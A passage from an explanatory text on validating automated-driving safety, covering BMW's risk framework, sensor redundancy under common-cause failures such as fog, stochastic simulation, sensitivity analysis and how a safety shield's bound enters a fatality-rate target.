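- **Divided failure rates.** It divides a rare failure into several less rare ones that must coincide, and measures each of them on the road.

The third method works only if the separate failures are at least partly independent. BMW's framework shows how large the benefit can be and how easily it disappears.

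### BMW's risk calculation

Werling and colleagues' safety framework begins by defining the product, including a risk acceptance criterion. Engineers then identify scenarios in which the car could behave dangerously, design redundancy for them, and collect data on what remains uncertain in each. They estimate the remaining risk by simulation. BMW's traffic-jam system is Level 3, so the EU's driverless rule does not apply to it, but the same calculation would suit a driverless car.

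Werling and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is chance in the world, such as whether a particular pedestrian steps out. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, such as whether 2% or 3% of pedestrians step out, and more data reduces it. A shield built from sampled data treats the two separately, using ν for the first and the confidence level for the second, whereas Werling and colleagues combine them into one estimate.

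Their three-sensor example, in which braking fails if at least two sensors miss the pedestrian, shows how. The first sensor missed nobody in 1,000 encounters, but its true miss probability is probably not zero. Averaging over all the values that fit the data gives (k + 1)/(n + 2) for k misses in n encounters, if every miss probability was equally plausible beforehand. For the first sensor, this is 1/1002. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ as the three estimates, the probability that braking fails is

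p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The last term corrects for counting the case in which all three miss several times. (The framework's authors warn that they chose their numbers for clarity rather than realism.)

A single number is easy to compare with an acceptance criterion, but it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from ignorance. A black-box test with a hundred times as much data, 100,000 successful stops, would give about the same average estimate, but a 95% upper limit three times as high. An assessor may therefore want to see both the average estimate and the upper limit.

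### How a common cause undoes the saving

In a first analysis, Werling and colleagues assume that a camera, a lidar and a radar miss independently because they work on different physical principles. This difference makes their misses less dependent, but they may still be correlated because all three sensors observe the same street in the same weather.

Suppose 1% of encounters happen in thick fog. To keep the arithmetic simple, all three sensors have the same miss probabilities, and they miss independently *within* each kind of weather:

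| Weather | Share of encounters | Each sensor misses | Braking fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fog | 1% | 0.1 | 0.028 |
| All | 100% | 0.002 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

An engineer who knew only the overall miss probability of 0.002 would multiply and get 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The true figure is 24 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the fog. The error comes from averaging over the weather before multiplying instead of afterwards, not from any fault in the sensor tests.

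Fog is at least a known cause. Engineers can measure the sensors separately in fog, do the multiplication for each kind of weather and average the results, which requires perhaps another 1,000 encounters. Or they can exclude fog from the operational design domain (ODD), provided the car reliably recognises it. BMW's framework addresses this sort of problem in its validation process, which screens influencing factors and analyses dependent performance.

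An unforeseen common cause is worse. For example, an unusual coat material might be hard for both the camera and the lidar to detect. Even if only one in 100 of the second sensor's misses has a cause that makes the third miss too, this adds 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability, nearly tripling it.

The original 1,000 encounters cannot rule this out. They contain few misses and presumably no joint ones, but seeing no joint misses in 1,000 encounters only shows, with 95% confidence, that joint misses happen in fewer than 3 in 1,000. That limit is almost 300 times the calculated failure probability. To lower it to 10⁻⁵ by counting, the engineers would need 300,000 encounters without a joint miss. That would mean testing the system as a black box again and losing the hundredfold saving.

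The case for independence therefore has to come mostly from engineering arguments: separate power supplies, different wavelengths, different training data, and tests aimed at conditions that might affect several sensors at once. These arguments can be good, but the figure of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is only as reliable as they are, however precise the sensor tests are.

### Simulation and sensitivity analysis

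Most real scenarios are too complicated for a formula with three terms. BMW's framework therefore uses stochastic simulation. In general, this means drawing random values for everything uncertain, running the scenario, recording the outcome and repeating the process many times. For the crosswalk, a program could:

1. Draw the weather, the car's initial speed, and the pedestrian's position and walking speed.
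2. Draw the errors of each sensor from a model of how it performs in that weather.
3. Run the planner, the shield and a model of the brakes.
4. If there is a collision, convert the impact speed into a probability of death.
5. Average over all runs, and multiply by the number of such encounters per hour.

Drawing the weather first keeps the common cause in the calculation, because all the sensors then get their errors from the same fog.

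Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁵ to within about 10% takes roughly ten million runs with plain sampling. The program can cut that number by a factor of 50 by simulating only encounters in which the pedestrian steps out and multiplying the result by 0.02. Ciuffo and colleagues note that the method's main weakness is that its results are valid only if the scenarios are complete enough and the models of the sensors' limits are accurate.

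Sensitivity analysis then shows which inputs matter. A local analysis measures how the result changes when one input changes slightly. In the crosswalk calculation, a 10% increase in either the probability of stepping out or the share of collisions that are fatal raises the risk by 10%, so by this measure the two inputs look equally important.

A global analysis varies all the inputs over the whole range that the data allow, and can give a very different ranking. Data from 10,000 recordings put the probability of a pedestrian stepping out between 0.017 and 0.024, which can raise the risk by about a fifth. The probability of a joint sensor miss could be anywhere between zero and 0.003, which can raise the risk of a braking failure almost 300-fold. A manufacturer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on looking for joint misses rather than on counting more pedestrians. An assessor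 can use the same ranking to decide which evidence to read first.

### Where the shield's bound enters

A shield's violation probability covers one part of such a calculation, the part in which perception is right, the hardware works and the traffic behaves as in the model. For one type of encounter, a simple version would be

deaths per hour ≤ f × (ν + m) × d + h

Here f is the number of encounters per hour, ν is the shield's bound for one encounter, m is the probability of a violation because perception missed somebody, d is the share of violations that are fatal, and h is the contribution of hardware faults. Adding ν and m is conservative because it assumes that the shield provides no protection when perception fails.

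Even with a perfect shield (ν = 0), the risk from the other terms remains. Suppose that perception misses a pedestrian at the kerb with BMW's illustrative probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and that the car then keeps its speed and does not brake. If the pedestrian steps out 2% of the time and is hit in 90% of those cases, m is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. With ten encounters an hour and one death in ten collisions, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, twice the EU figure. With the foggy sensors, the rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

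Hardware failures also count toward the 10⁻⁷ target. The ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour applies to each safety goal, so if every such failure were fatal, ten safety goals at the limit would use up the whole target. Most failures are not fatal, and good hardware fails less often than the limit allows, but a manufacturer that allocated the entire 10⁻⁷ to the shield would leave no allowance for brake failures.

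Ciuffo and colleagues also warn that adding up residual risks can mislead, because the relevant failures tend to occur in rare conditions. The formula above has this problem if its inputs are averages. In fog, m rises, and pedestrians who cannot see the car well may also step out more often than the traffic model assumes, which would make ν inaccurate. Engineers should therefore calculate the sum for each set of conditions and then average the results, as with the sensors.

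Multiplying the planner's failure rate by the shield's bound gives the combined failure rate only if the two fail independently, the same assumption made in the three-sensor calculation. If the planner makes a dangerous choice in 1 of 10,000 encounters and the shield's bound is 1 failure in 10,000, the product is 10⁻⁸. But if both use the same list of objects, and half of the planner's dangerous choices happen because a person is missing from it, the shield will let all of those through. The combined rate is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, five thousand times the product.

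A total risk bound avoids this mistake because it holds for every planner, so the manufacturer can put ν into the calculation without knowing how often the planner errs. However, the bound is no lower for a careful planner. To claim a lower risk, the manufacturer would have to measure how the planner and the shield fail together, which needs about as many encounters as the black-box test that the shield was supposed to replace.
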